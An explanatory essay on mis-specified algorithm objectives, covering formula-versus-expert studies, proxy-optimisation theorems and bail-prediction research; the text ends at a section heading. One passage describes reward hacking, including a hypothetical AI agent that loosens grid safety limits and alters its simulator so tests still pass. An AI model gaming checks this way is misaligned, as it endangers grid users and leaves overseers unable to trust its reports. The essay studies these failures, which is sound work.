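# When algorithms are not the best decision tool: eight cases of mis-specified objectives

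## What an algorithm optimises, and when formulas beat people

A decision algorithm is a fixed procedure that takes information about a case and returns either a decision or a score that someone can use to make one. Lenders use them to price loans, insurers to set premiums and employers to sift applications. Some are short sums that a clerk could do on paper, while others are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Whatever its size, an algorithm can optimise only for the aim its designers chose, using only the facts they gave it.

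Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since the middle of the twentieth century, and have mostly found the formulas at least as accurate. More recently, computer scientists have proved that strongly optimising an incomplete objective can leave people worse off than they were before any optimisation. These findings are compatible because the psychologists tested how well a procedure meets an agreed target, while the proofs concern objectives that leave out something people care about. Each of the eight cases below shows a different gap between what an algorithm optimised and what the people relying on it wanted.

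### The parts of a decision algorithm

Suppose a dental practice loses money whenever a patient misses an appointment. Its manager buys software that picks, each afternoon, which of the next day's patients the receptionist should phone.

The software's *objective* is the quantity its builders set it to maximise or minimise. In this practice, the software is set to minimise the money lost to empty chairs. To do this, it uses a model that predicts whether the booking system will record "did not attend" against a patient's name. That entry is the model's *target*, the measured outcome it learns to predict. The entry is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that people want but find hard to measure. A patient who forgot and a patient who rang in ill an hour beforehand may get the same entry, although a reminder would have helped only the patient who forgot.

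*Features* are the information about a case that the algorithm takes as input, such as the number of appointments the patient has missed before, the weeks since booking and the hour of the day. *Weights* set how much each feature counts. The designers can choose the weights by hand or have a computer fit them to last year's appointments. Even if a computer fits them, somebody has still decided that last year is a fair guide and which features to include. The algorithm then produces a score, such as a 35 percent chance that this patient will miss tomorrow's appointment.

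To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose the *threshold* above which the receptionist phones a patient, and that choice depends on which losses they count. Suppose a call takes £3 of staff time, an empty slot costs the practice £60, and calling prevents one in six of the missed appointments that would otherwise occur. If a patient's chance of missing is p, a call saves £60 × p/6, or 10p pounds, on average. That exceeds £3 when p is above 0.30, so the manager sets the threshold at 30 percent. If the manager also counts the harm to a patient whose tooth decays for another six months, and values that at £60 as well, the saving doubles to 20p pounds and the threshold falls to 15 percent, even though the predictions are the same.

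An algorithm usually has a *constraint* too. The receptionist has time for twenty calls, so the software keeps at most the twenty highest scores. The algorithm also has a *time horizon*, the period over which it counts gains and losses. In this practice the horizon is a single day, so the algorithm doesn't count the loss of a patient who tires of the reminders and moves to another dentist next spring.

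Someone who worked for the practice chose every one of these parts. Patients want healthy teeth, and the manager's objective serves that wish only as far as filling chairs does. An objective is *mis-specified* when it differs from what the people relying on the decision want from it. The most common cause is probably an *omitted objective*, something the decision-maker cares about but the algorithm's objective leaves out. Economists call the resulting error omitted-payoff bias. It can happen without bad faith, because the practice pays for the software and so people thought to enter only the practice's losses.

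Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that when algorithms prove unsuitable in use, the trouble often starts when designers first turn a task into a prediction problem. Borrowing the idea of validity from the social sciences, they call a predictive algorithm valid when it predicts what its users think it predicts. Their standard example is a model that predicts re-arrest but that its users take to predict re-offending. Police arrest people of some races more than others even for crimes that all races commit at similar rates, so the model can look accurate about arrests and be quite inaccurate about crime. Testing it on more of the same records would not reveal the mistake, because those records also measure arrests. Coston and colleagues therefore want designers to settle validity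 before fairness, which is hard to assess in a model that predicts the wrong thing.

### Formulas against experts

If the target is sensible and everyone accepts it, the remaining task is to combine the features into a prediction, which people do surprisingly badly.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared two ways of combining information already collected about a case in his short 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over informally, sometimes with colleagues; in the mechanical method, an equation or other explicit rule produces the answer. Grove and Meehl later used these definitions in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Meehl collected twenty head-to-head tests of the two methods, predicting outcomes such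 as academic results, recovery after electroshock therapy and parole violation. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Don’t Touch the Computer*, the statistical method won or tied in almost every test, and only one study could, on a generous reading, be counted as a win for the humans.

The equation need not be a good one. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, looked at linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. He called a model "proper" if a statistical procedure had chosen the weights to fit the outcome as closely as possible, and "improper" if the weights were set another way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal. His example was 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty had rated on a five-point scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding".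 The features were each student's entrance-test score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of their undergraduate college.

The admissions committee's average rating correlated .19 with the later faculty rating, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A proper model, which uses fitted weights, reached .38 on students whose data were not used to fit it. When Dawes put the three features on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation was .48. Squaring these correlations shows that the committee's ratings account for under 4 percent of the variation in faculty ratings, the fitted weights for about 14 percent, and the equal weights for about 23 percent.

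The comparison is weaker than those numbers make it look. Dawes could score the committee on only 23 of the 111 students because it changed its rating scale from year to year. All of them had been admitted, so the test leaves out the rejected applicants, whom the committee may have judged well. But *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour, also found mechanical methods more accurate, by about 10 percent on average. The mechanical method was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The clinician was more accurate in no more than 5 percent, according to a later summary by Meehl that Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which leaves roughly half the studies as near-ties.

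Formulas rarely do worse than experts, which matters to anyone who has to pay for the expert, but the usual slogan that formulas beat experts overstates things a little. In mental health, the margin looks modest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covering 67 studies over 56 years, reports only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

Dawes argues that a crude sum does so well against people with years of training because experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom eventually died. Expert doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival when a regression model combined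 them.

People struggle partly because they have no consistent way to weigh unlike things against each other. One applicant may have a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, while another has 680 and 3.7. Most judges agree that the stronger figure should make up for the weaker, but few know how widely either figure varies among applicants or how well it predicts anything. They therefore improvise the weights and change them from one day to the next, whereas an equation applies the same weights every time.

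A formula can beat an expert even when its weights come from that expert's own judgements, because it applies them consistently. Researchers can fit a linear model to an expert's past judgements, without using the actual outcomes, and then use the model to predict new cases. Dawes calls this technique bootstrapping. The model keeps the expert's policy but removes the day-to-day inconsistency. In one study he reports, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and the model of each judge was more accurate than the judge. In another, 26 of 29 clinical psychologists were less accurate than their models. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers identified future bankruptcies slightly better than their models did (74 percent correct against 72). A reanalysis that rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios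 reversed that result, with 72 percent of the models outperforming their officers.

Equal weights can beat fitted ones because weights fitted to a small sample reflect its accidents as well as real patterns. Equal weights avoid this problem because they are set without using the outcomes. Dawes reports that fitted weights need something like 15 or 20 observations for every feature before they predict new cases better than equal weights do.

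These findings come with three conditions that matter for the cases ahead. First, Dawes's claim is that no study had shown clinical judgement to be superior when both sides used "the same codable input variables", so it does not cover an expert who knows something that isn't in the file. Second, a higher score on each feature must go with a better outcome whatever the other scores are, and it takes someone who understands the field to arrange that. Third, the studies score both sides on an outcome that somebody could measure. Dawes wrote that a graduate school would like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define well and which would take at least twenty years to observe, so his example used faculty ratings instead. A formula may predict those ratings better than a committee does, but whether it also picks better psychologists depends on how good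 a proxy the ratings are.

### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl himself described the clearest case for departing from the formula. A model gives a man a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but you then learn that he is in hospital with a broken leg. The model has no feature for broken legs, so anyone who sticks to its prediction will be wrong.

A sensible response would be to let people override the algorithm when they see a reason to. The difficulty is what they count as a reason. A broken leg is rare, easy to verify, and decisive on its own. Most of what strikes an expert as special about a case has none of these qualities, and according to Behavioral Scientist, people end up "seeing broken legs everywhere". It describes an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants predicted the success of business students and earned money for accuracy. In practice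 rounds, they could see that an algorithm generally did far better than they did, but they mostly declined to use it. The researchers' explanation was that participants remembered the algorithm's occasional stupid mistakes but not their own more frequent ones.

Experiments can settle whether a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone, at least for the tasks that researchers have tried. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two combined. These gave 370 measurements from 106 experiments. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples (Hedges' g).

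On the performance that the experimenters measured, systems that combined people and algorithms beat people working alone by an average of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two working alone by an average of 0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

Whether people or the AI do better alone depends on the task, and the effect of combining them differs sharply between the two cases. Adding people lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI alone was better than the people alone, while adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 over people alone where the people were better. The pattern is clear in one set of experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73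 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This ability matters a great deal because the human had the final word in more than 95 percent of the systems they studied. Displaying the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average, which is a problem for the many proposals that rely on explanations to keep a human reviewer useful.

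These results call for some caution because they vary enormously between experiments, many participants were crowdworkers or students, and the AI systems are now several generations old, as the experiments all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19 from combining a person with AI, but with only 34 measurements this could be chance. Only three experiments tested the obvious alternative of dividing the work in advance, with separate sub-tasks for the person and the AI. Their average gain was positive but far from statistically significant.

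A deeper limit is that the experimenters chose the measure of success beforehand. A reviewer who overrides an algorithm because it ignores something that the measure also ignores will appear in such a study as a source of error. That is fair if the measure is well chosen, but if it is mis-specified, the study's results would support removing the one person in the process who was considering what the measure leaves out.

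### Why optimising harder can make things worse

An incomplete objective is better than none up to a point, and that point can be located. If full dental chairs are partly correlated with healthy teeth, then filling more chairs should make teeth somewhat healthier, and a more powerful algorithm should deliver more of both until that point is reached.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that acts for a human. The state of the world has L attributes, and the human's utility U increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so at the edge of what is feasible the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human cannot list everything she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes. The robot then changes the state step by step until the proxy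 is as high as possible.

Their first theorem shows that if the process settles down, every attribute the proxy left out ends at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy does count, and get a higher proxy score, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the human to that level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every such proxy if and only if, for each level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a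 state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns will usually produce this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, these sets are compact if the benefit of each attribute relative to the resources it requires shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

A small example, simpler than the one in their paper, shows the mechanism. Someone has 12 units to split among three goods, in amounts x1, x2 and x3. The true value of a split is ln x1 + ln x2 + ln x3, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The proxy is ln x1 + ln x2, which leaves out the third good. An optimiser starts from a split with a large share in the third good and moves units from it to the other two.

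| Split (x1, x2, x3) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 10) | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| (5.9, 5.9, 0.2) | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| (5.99, 5.99, 0.02) | 3.58 | −0.33 |

The first move is a great improvement. The third good was plentiful and the others were scarce, so raising a proxy that ignores the third good happened to raise the true value too. The best possible split is (4, 4, 4), and after that each unit taken from the third good loses more value than it adds elsewhere. Somebody watching only the proxy would see progress at every move, even the last one in the table, which adds 0.03 to the proxy but takes 2.27 off the true value. Further moves could add almost nothing to the proxy, which can never exceed 2 ln 6 (about 3.58), while the true value would fall without limit.

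The result depends on several features of the example. If the third good cannot fall below 2 units, true value ends at 3.91, still well above the starting value of 2.30. It ends lower than it began only if the floor is below about 0.29. If a plain sum replaces the logarithms, so that true value is x1 + x2 + x3, the total stays at 12 however the optimiser moves the units; there are no diminishing returns, and compactness fails. If the third good draws on a separate supply, the optimiser gains nothing by cutting it. The optimiser also has to keep going. If it is too weak to go past (5, 5, 2), or somebody switches it off there, its owner is better off than at the start.

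This last condition explains why the theorem does not contradict the evidence for simple formulas. Dawes's equal-weights sum only ranks applicants; it cannot change the world to raise its own score. The reminder software has little more power to do so. The argument applies more strongly as an algorithm controls more of the resources involved, or searches more widely for ways to raise its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that ranks online content, in which four attributes compete for a user's limited attention: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of them the proxy includes, overall utility eventually falls below where it started.

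Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work within their model. The simplest is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. Gains in a suitably built proxy are then real gains. But this rules out some improvements. In the example, holding the third good at 10 leaves 2 units for the others, and the starting split of those units is already the best one, so the robot can do nothing useful. The method also requires the robot to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has managed to list, and they concede that this will be hard to build.

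Their other remedy lets the human change the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot might waste resources in the worst possible way, because the human's safest course is then to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. The human should put into the proxy the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. Small steps will then increase utility until the next-best attribute brings as much for the same resources, at which point she has to stop the robot or revise the proxy. In the example, she would choose the first two goods and stop at (4, 4, 4).

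Combining both remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each turn the human names the attributes that bring the most and the least utility for the resources they use, and the robot trades between those two, keeping the others fixed. From (1, 1, 10) this could lead to (5.5, 1, 5.5), then (3.25, 3.25, 5.5), then (4.375, 3.25, 4.375), with true values of 3.41, 4.06 and 4.13, approaching the optimum of 4.16. The proof assumes that the human knows how much she values each attribute at the margin. The gradual version requires that the robot change the world slowly compared with her reaction time, and that she keep the power to intervene. Each of these conditions is demanding outside a model.

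### How much a designer would have to specify

The human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can always add another attribute to the list. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to quantify how much effort would make the list good enough, and argue that this much effort is unattainable when the AI system is very capable.

Marklund and colleagues study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system produced them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. They also invite *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on its measured objective without achieving what the designer intended. Most known examples are harmless, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, and designers can usually repair the objective once they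 notice the problem.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot whose joints are controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot given an arbitrary objective may turn the world into something unrecognisable in pursuit of a pattern that nobody wanted. Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two levels. On this account, incompetence is comparatively safe, and the danger comes from pursuing the wrong objective competently.

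Their main theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy. For the agent to stay above the safety threshold on average, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what arbitrary optimisation would achieve. The bound divides by p because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of fallbacks.

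They suggest that, for an AI agent that writes and runs a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries. They also imagine such an agent managing the code for an electricity grid, rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could rule out that trick, but nobody can write down all the others beforehand.

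How alarming this is depends on D, and the paper's figures for it are guesses. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, arbitrary optimisation would score about 0.001, and p is one in a million. The formula then requires roughly 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than an ordinary photograph. The requirement reaches terabytes for each outcome only if the score from arbitrary optimisation is so close to zero that writing it as a decimal would take trillions of zeros. Scores may be that low when outcomes are raw streams of data, nearly all of which are noise, but this is less clear once a system can recognise that similar outcomes are about equally good. The basic theorem excludes such generalisation because it treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others. A second version allows perfect generalisation within fixed groups of outcomes and none between them, and Marklund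 and colleagues leave anything more realistic to future work. They also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are desirable, and they note that systems whose parameters stay fixed after training are not explicitly maximising an objective when people use them.

They present the theorem as a formal version of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. They pair it with a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of a proxy and a limit on the agent's optimisation does better than an uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Developers already impose such limits when they stop training early or penalise a language model for drifting far from its starting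 point. Goldilocks' Law establishes that a right amount of optimisation exists but gives no method for finding it, and a developer who watches only the proxy can't tell when they have passed it.

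## Bail decisions: a prediction model compared with judges

Bail is probably the most favourable of the eight cases for an algorithm, because the law requires the judge to make a prediction. A person arrested in the United States normally comes before a judge within a day or two. The judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial, not whether the defendant is guilty. According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural-design organisation that worked on New York City's risk tool, a judge there can release the defendant on a promise to return, release him on conditions that don't involve money, require bail, or keep him in jail until trial. A defendant who can't pay the bail also stays in jail. According to the economist Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, about 500,000 people in US jails are awaiting trial, 65 percent of the jail population.

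New York judges make this choice by predicting whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, explain. In many other places judges also consider the danger of a new crime. A risk model makes the same prediction from the current charge, the defendant's record and usually his age. Its target is a missed court date or a new arrest among people whom judges released. (A new arrest is an imperfect proxy for a new crime, as Coston and colleagues pointed out.)

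Judges disagree a great deal about whom to release. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, report that the most lenient fifth of New York City judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than that of the strictest fifth. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so the gap comes from the judges rather than the cases they hear.

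### The New York simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past New York cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. The model ranks defendants by predicted risk, and the simulation releases them in order, starting with the lowest-risk, until it reaches a chosen number.

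When the model's predictions determine who is jailed in the simulation, crime falls by up to about 25 percent with as many people jailed as under the judges, or the number of people jailed falls by up to about 42 percent with the same amount of crime. The main New York simulation counts failures to appear in court as "crime". Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in a national dataset.

Both gains are possible because the judges ranked defendants poorly by risk. They released many people whom the model rated as high-risk and jailed others whom it rated as low-risk, so jailing some of the first group instead of some of the second improves outcomes without changing how many people are jailed.

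### Nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done

Such a claim is hard to check because many of the model's choices have no observed outcome. If the model would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have come back to court. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the judges' decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

Judges may jail people for reasons that are not in the file. Suppose a judge can see which teenagers belong to gangs, and releases only those who don't. The released teenagers will behave better than the jailed ones would have, even if their records look identical. A researcher who assumes the two groups are alike will make the algorithm look better than it is.

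Kleinberg and colleagues noticed that outcomes are missing only for defendants whom judges jailed. If the algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, we know whether he missed a court date, and jail would have prevented him from missing it. They could therefore test the algorithm by having it choose additional defendants to jail from among those a lenient judge had released.

In an invented example, Judge Lee releases 90 of every 100 defendants and Judge Stone releases 75. Their caseloads are alike because the court assigns cases at random. The researcher takes the 90 defendants Lee released and removes the 15 the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 75, the same number Stone released. If 9 of these 75 missed court, compared with 12 of Stone's, then the algorithm chose the extra 15 defendants to jail better than Stone did. Because Lee released all 90,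 their outcomes are known, and the researcher doesn't have to guess what a jailed person would have done.

The comparison is fair only if lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at noticing things the records don't show. Lee chose her own 10 to jail before the algorithm started, so its results partly depend on what she noticed. The comparison also can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the most lenient judges jail.

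The headline simulation goes further by re-ranking every defendant. To do this, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records, and hidden information such as gang membership could bias those estimates. The evidence that the algorithm ranks people better than judges do is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact figures of 25 and 42 percent.

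### What a judge may want besides low risk

A judge who releases a riskier defendant and jails a safer one may have predicted badly, or she may have predicted well but cared about something the model leaves out. Comparing her with an algorithm on only part of her objective is an error that Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted-payoff bias.

Let p be the chance that a defendant misbehaves if released, M the harm his misbehaviour would do, and J the harm of jailing him. A judge who weighs all three should release him when p × M is less than J. If M and J are the same for everyone, she only needs to rank defendants by p, which a good prediction model can do for her. But if M or J varies, ranking by p can put defendants in the wrong order for release, even when every prediction is accurate.

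Suppose a judge must jail one of two defendants, and a missed court date by either would do 50 units of harm (M = 50). Anna has a 40 percent chance of missing court, but she has a job and two children, so jailing her does 30 units of harm. Ben has a 25 percent chance of missing court, and because he has few ties, jailing him does 10. If the judge jails Ben, the expected harm is 10 from jail plus 20 from Anna's possible absence, or 30 in total. The algorithm jails Anna because her risk is higher, which brings the expected harm to 30 plus 12.5, or 42.5. Jailing Ben is the better decision, but a study that counts only missed court dates would record it as a mistake.

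Kleinberg and colleagues tested two objectives that a judge might have but their model lacked. The first was preventing violence, since a judge might accept more missed court dates to keep dangerous people in jail. They looked at categories of crime separately and found that the simulated policy reduced all of them, including violent crime. The second was racial equity, and they found that the algorithm could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities. Both findings address the concerns well, within the limits of what arrest records can show.

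The harm that jail does to people's jobs and families is harder to assess, because court and arrest records don't measure it. The simulation in which the algorithm jails fewer people gives indirect evidence. If the number jailed falls by 42 percent, the total harm falls too, unless the people the algorithm jails would lose at least 72 percent more, on average, than the people judges jail (1 divided by 0.58 is about 1.72). That seems unlikely, though nobody has measured it. In the simulation that jails the same number of people and cuts crime, total harm rises if the people the algorithm jails would lose any more on average. A judge could fairly object that the algorithm reduces crime there by jailing more people like Anna.

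How much weight the reply deserves depends partly on the law. Some jurisdictions let a judge consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence of how the defendant will behave. In those jurisdictions, a judge who releases Anna for her children's sake has an aim the law doesn't allow, and an algorithm that ignores that aim is consistent with the law. Anyone who thinks the children should count will still consider the objective mis-specified.

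Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that a key problem was judges responding to "noise" as if it were signal, which bears on whether judges have hidden aims at all. This conclusion is hard to confirm from misconduct data alone, because a release prompted by a sick child who isn't in the file looks the same as a release on a whim.

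Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, later studied 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York. He estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The remaining judges may or may not predict well. Rambachan cautioned that replacing judges with an algorithm would not necessarily be an improvement, because that depends on the goals of the criminal justice system.

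### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Places that adopt a risk model usually show its output to the judge and leave the decision to her. Whether this helps depends on what she does when she disagrees with it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk score. Judges there often override the score's recommendations.

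Angelova and colleagues wanted to separate judges who predict badly from judges who simply prefer to release more people, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they compared misconduct among those people with estimated misconduct among the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. Some of the low scorers had been detained, so their misconduct if released could not be observed, which is the selective labels problem again. To estimate it, the researchers measured how misconduct among low scorers varied with the share of them each judge released, then extended the trend to a judge who released them all.

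On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ten percent of the judges beat the algorithm, but the other 90 percent did worse than it would have done at the same release rate, and nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The good judges were hard to identify because they were similar to the rest in demographics, politics, years of experience and leniency. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

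The stronger judges also used the recorded information in much the same way as their colleagues, overriding at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions from the recorded facts, much as Dawes did with his experts. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, which is the usual result and suggests that their departures from it were mostly noise. The stronger judges did better than their model, so they seem to have used relevant information that wasn't in the file.

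The weaker judges also became much more likely to jail low-risk people after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The stronger judges largely ignored such events. This is clearer evidence of error than a high misconduct rate, because a stranger's crime isn't a fact about the defendant, and no objective the model leaves out would obviously make it relevant to the judge's decision.

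Angelova and colleagues also found that the weaker judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, while the stronger judges generally narrowed it. A trade-off in favor of racial fairness therefore does not explain the weaker judges' lower accuracy. The law in this city allows judges to consider only what bears on the risk of misconduct, so it is reasonable to treat limiting misconduct as their objective. Where the law lets judges consider other factors, the same method would count some deliberate mercy as poor prediction.

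If a court could tell which judges are in the best tenth, it could let them override the score and require the others to follow it. Finding out would take years of outcomes for each judge, and a court administrator would find it hard to tell a judge that their overrides were no better than chance.

### Kentucky

An algorithm can also change judges' decisions without giving them new information. Albright studied a reform in Kentucky, where judges set bail in phone calls with court staff that last a few minutes. The staff use a checklist to calculate a risk score, where 0 to 5 points is low, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and tell the judge only the level. Judges already had this information before June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which judges could override by saying a few words.

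The recommendation covered about 90 percent of cases, whereas only 32 percent of defendants had been getting bail without money before. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing, before and after the change. The recommendation raised the use of lenient bail by 50 percent. That increase would take it from about a third of cases to roughly half, so judges were still departing from the recommendation very often. Angelova and colleagues cite Albright's work and an earlier study by Megan Stevenson (2018) as evidence that frequent overrides are normal.

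Since the predictions had not changed, better prediction can't explain the effect. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, people can blame the judge, but she can now point to the law. If she jails somebody who would have behaved well, nobody will find out. Selective labels therefore affect judges' incentives as well as researchers' data, and they push judges towards jail. The algorithm's objective omits a judge's wish to avoid blame, but the public has little reason to preserve that wish.

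Judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores.

### The Dane County trial

The most direct evidence on a tool in use comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomised the use of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the tool's development. The PSA uses nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, and excludes race and gender. It gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear and the risk of new criminal activity, plus a warning flag for violence. A second formula combines these with some local policies to produce a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit.

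From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials received the PSA in a random half of first hearings. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 for new criminal activity, 45 percent got a signature bond when the official saw the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the official didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

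These changes had no detectable effect on new criminal activity, failures to appear, violence, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, also found little overall effect, but it found suggestive evidence that the PSA widened a gap in how women and men were treated.

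Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where rates of failing to appear rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. Cash bail may also do little to change behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

The PSA never decided alone in the trial, but researchers can partly work out how well it would have done. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the PSA, his decisions compared with its recommendations as follows.

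| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge released the 195 defendants in the top right without a deposit, so their behaviour is on record. Following the PSA would have meant unnecessary cash bail for each one who behaved well. Nobody knows how the 89 in the bottom left would have behaved without cash bail, because the judge imposed it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results for the PSA that the data allow, and used both halves of the trial to narrow the range.

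Even so, the PSA alone did worse than the judge alone. It imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail, especially on non-white defendants, and did not significantly reduce the number of cases where cash bail was needed but not required. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge and imposed more unnecessary cash bail. Showing the PSA to the judge did not significantly change his error rate.

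The result against the PSA depends heavily on how harsh the PSA was. It recommended cash bail in 36 percent of the 943 cases, while the judge set it in 25 percent. New violent crime occurred in about 5 percent of cases. If unnecessary cash bail and a wrong release count as equally bad, and bail deters almost nobody, never setting cash bail would be wrong in about 5 percent of cases. The judge must be wrong in at least 20 percent, and the PSA in at least 31 percent. On this measure, whoever sets cash bail less often will nearly always look more accurate, regardless of how well they identify who would commit a new violent crime.

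Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with part of this problem by varying how bad one error is assumed to be relative to the other. For failure to appear, the evidence favours the judge when an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, it favours the judge when an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence, though many people would put the ratio well below that. At lower ratios the evidence is inconclusive. It never favours the PSA, even when an unnecessary cash bail is treated as a hundredth as bad as the other error.

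### Why the simulation and the trial point different ways

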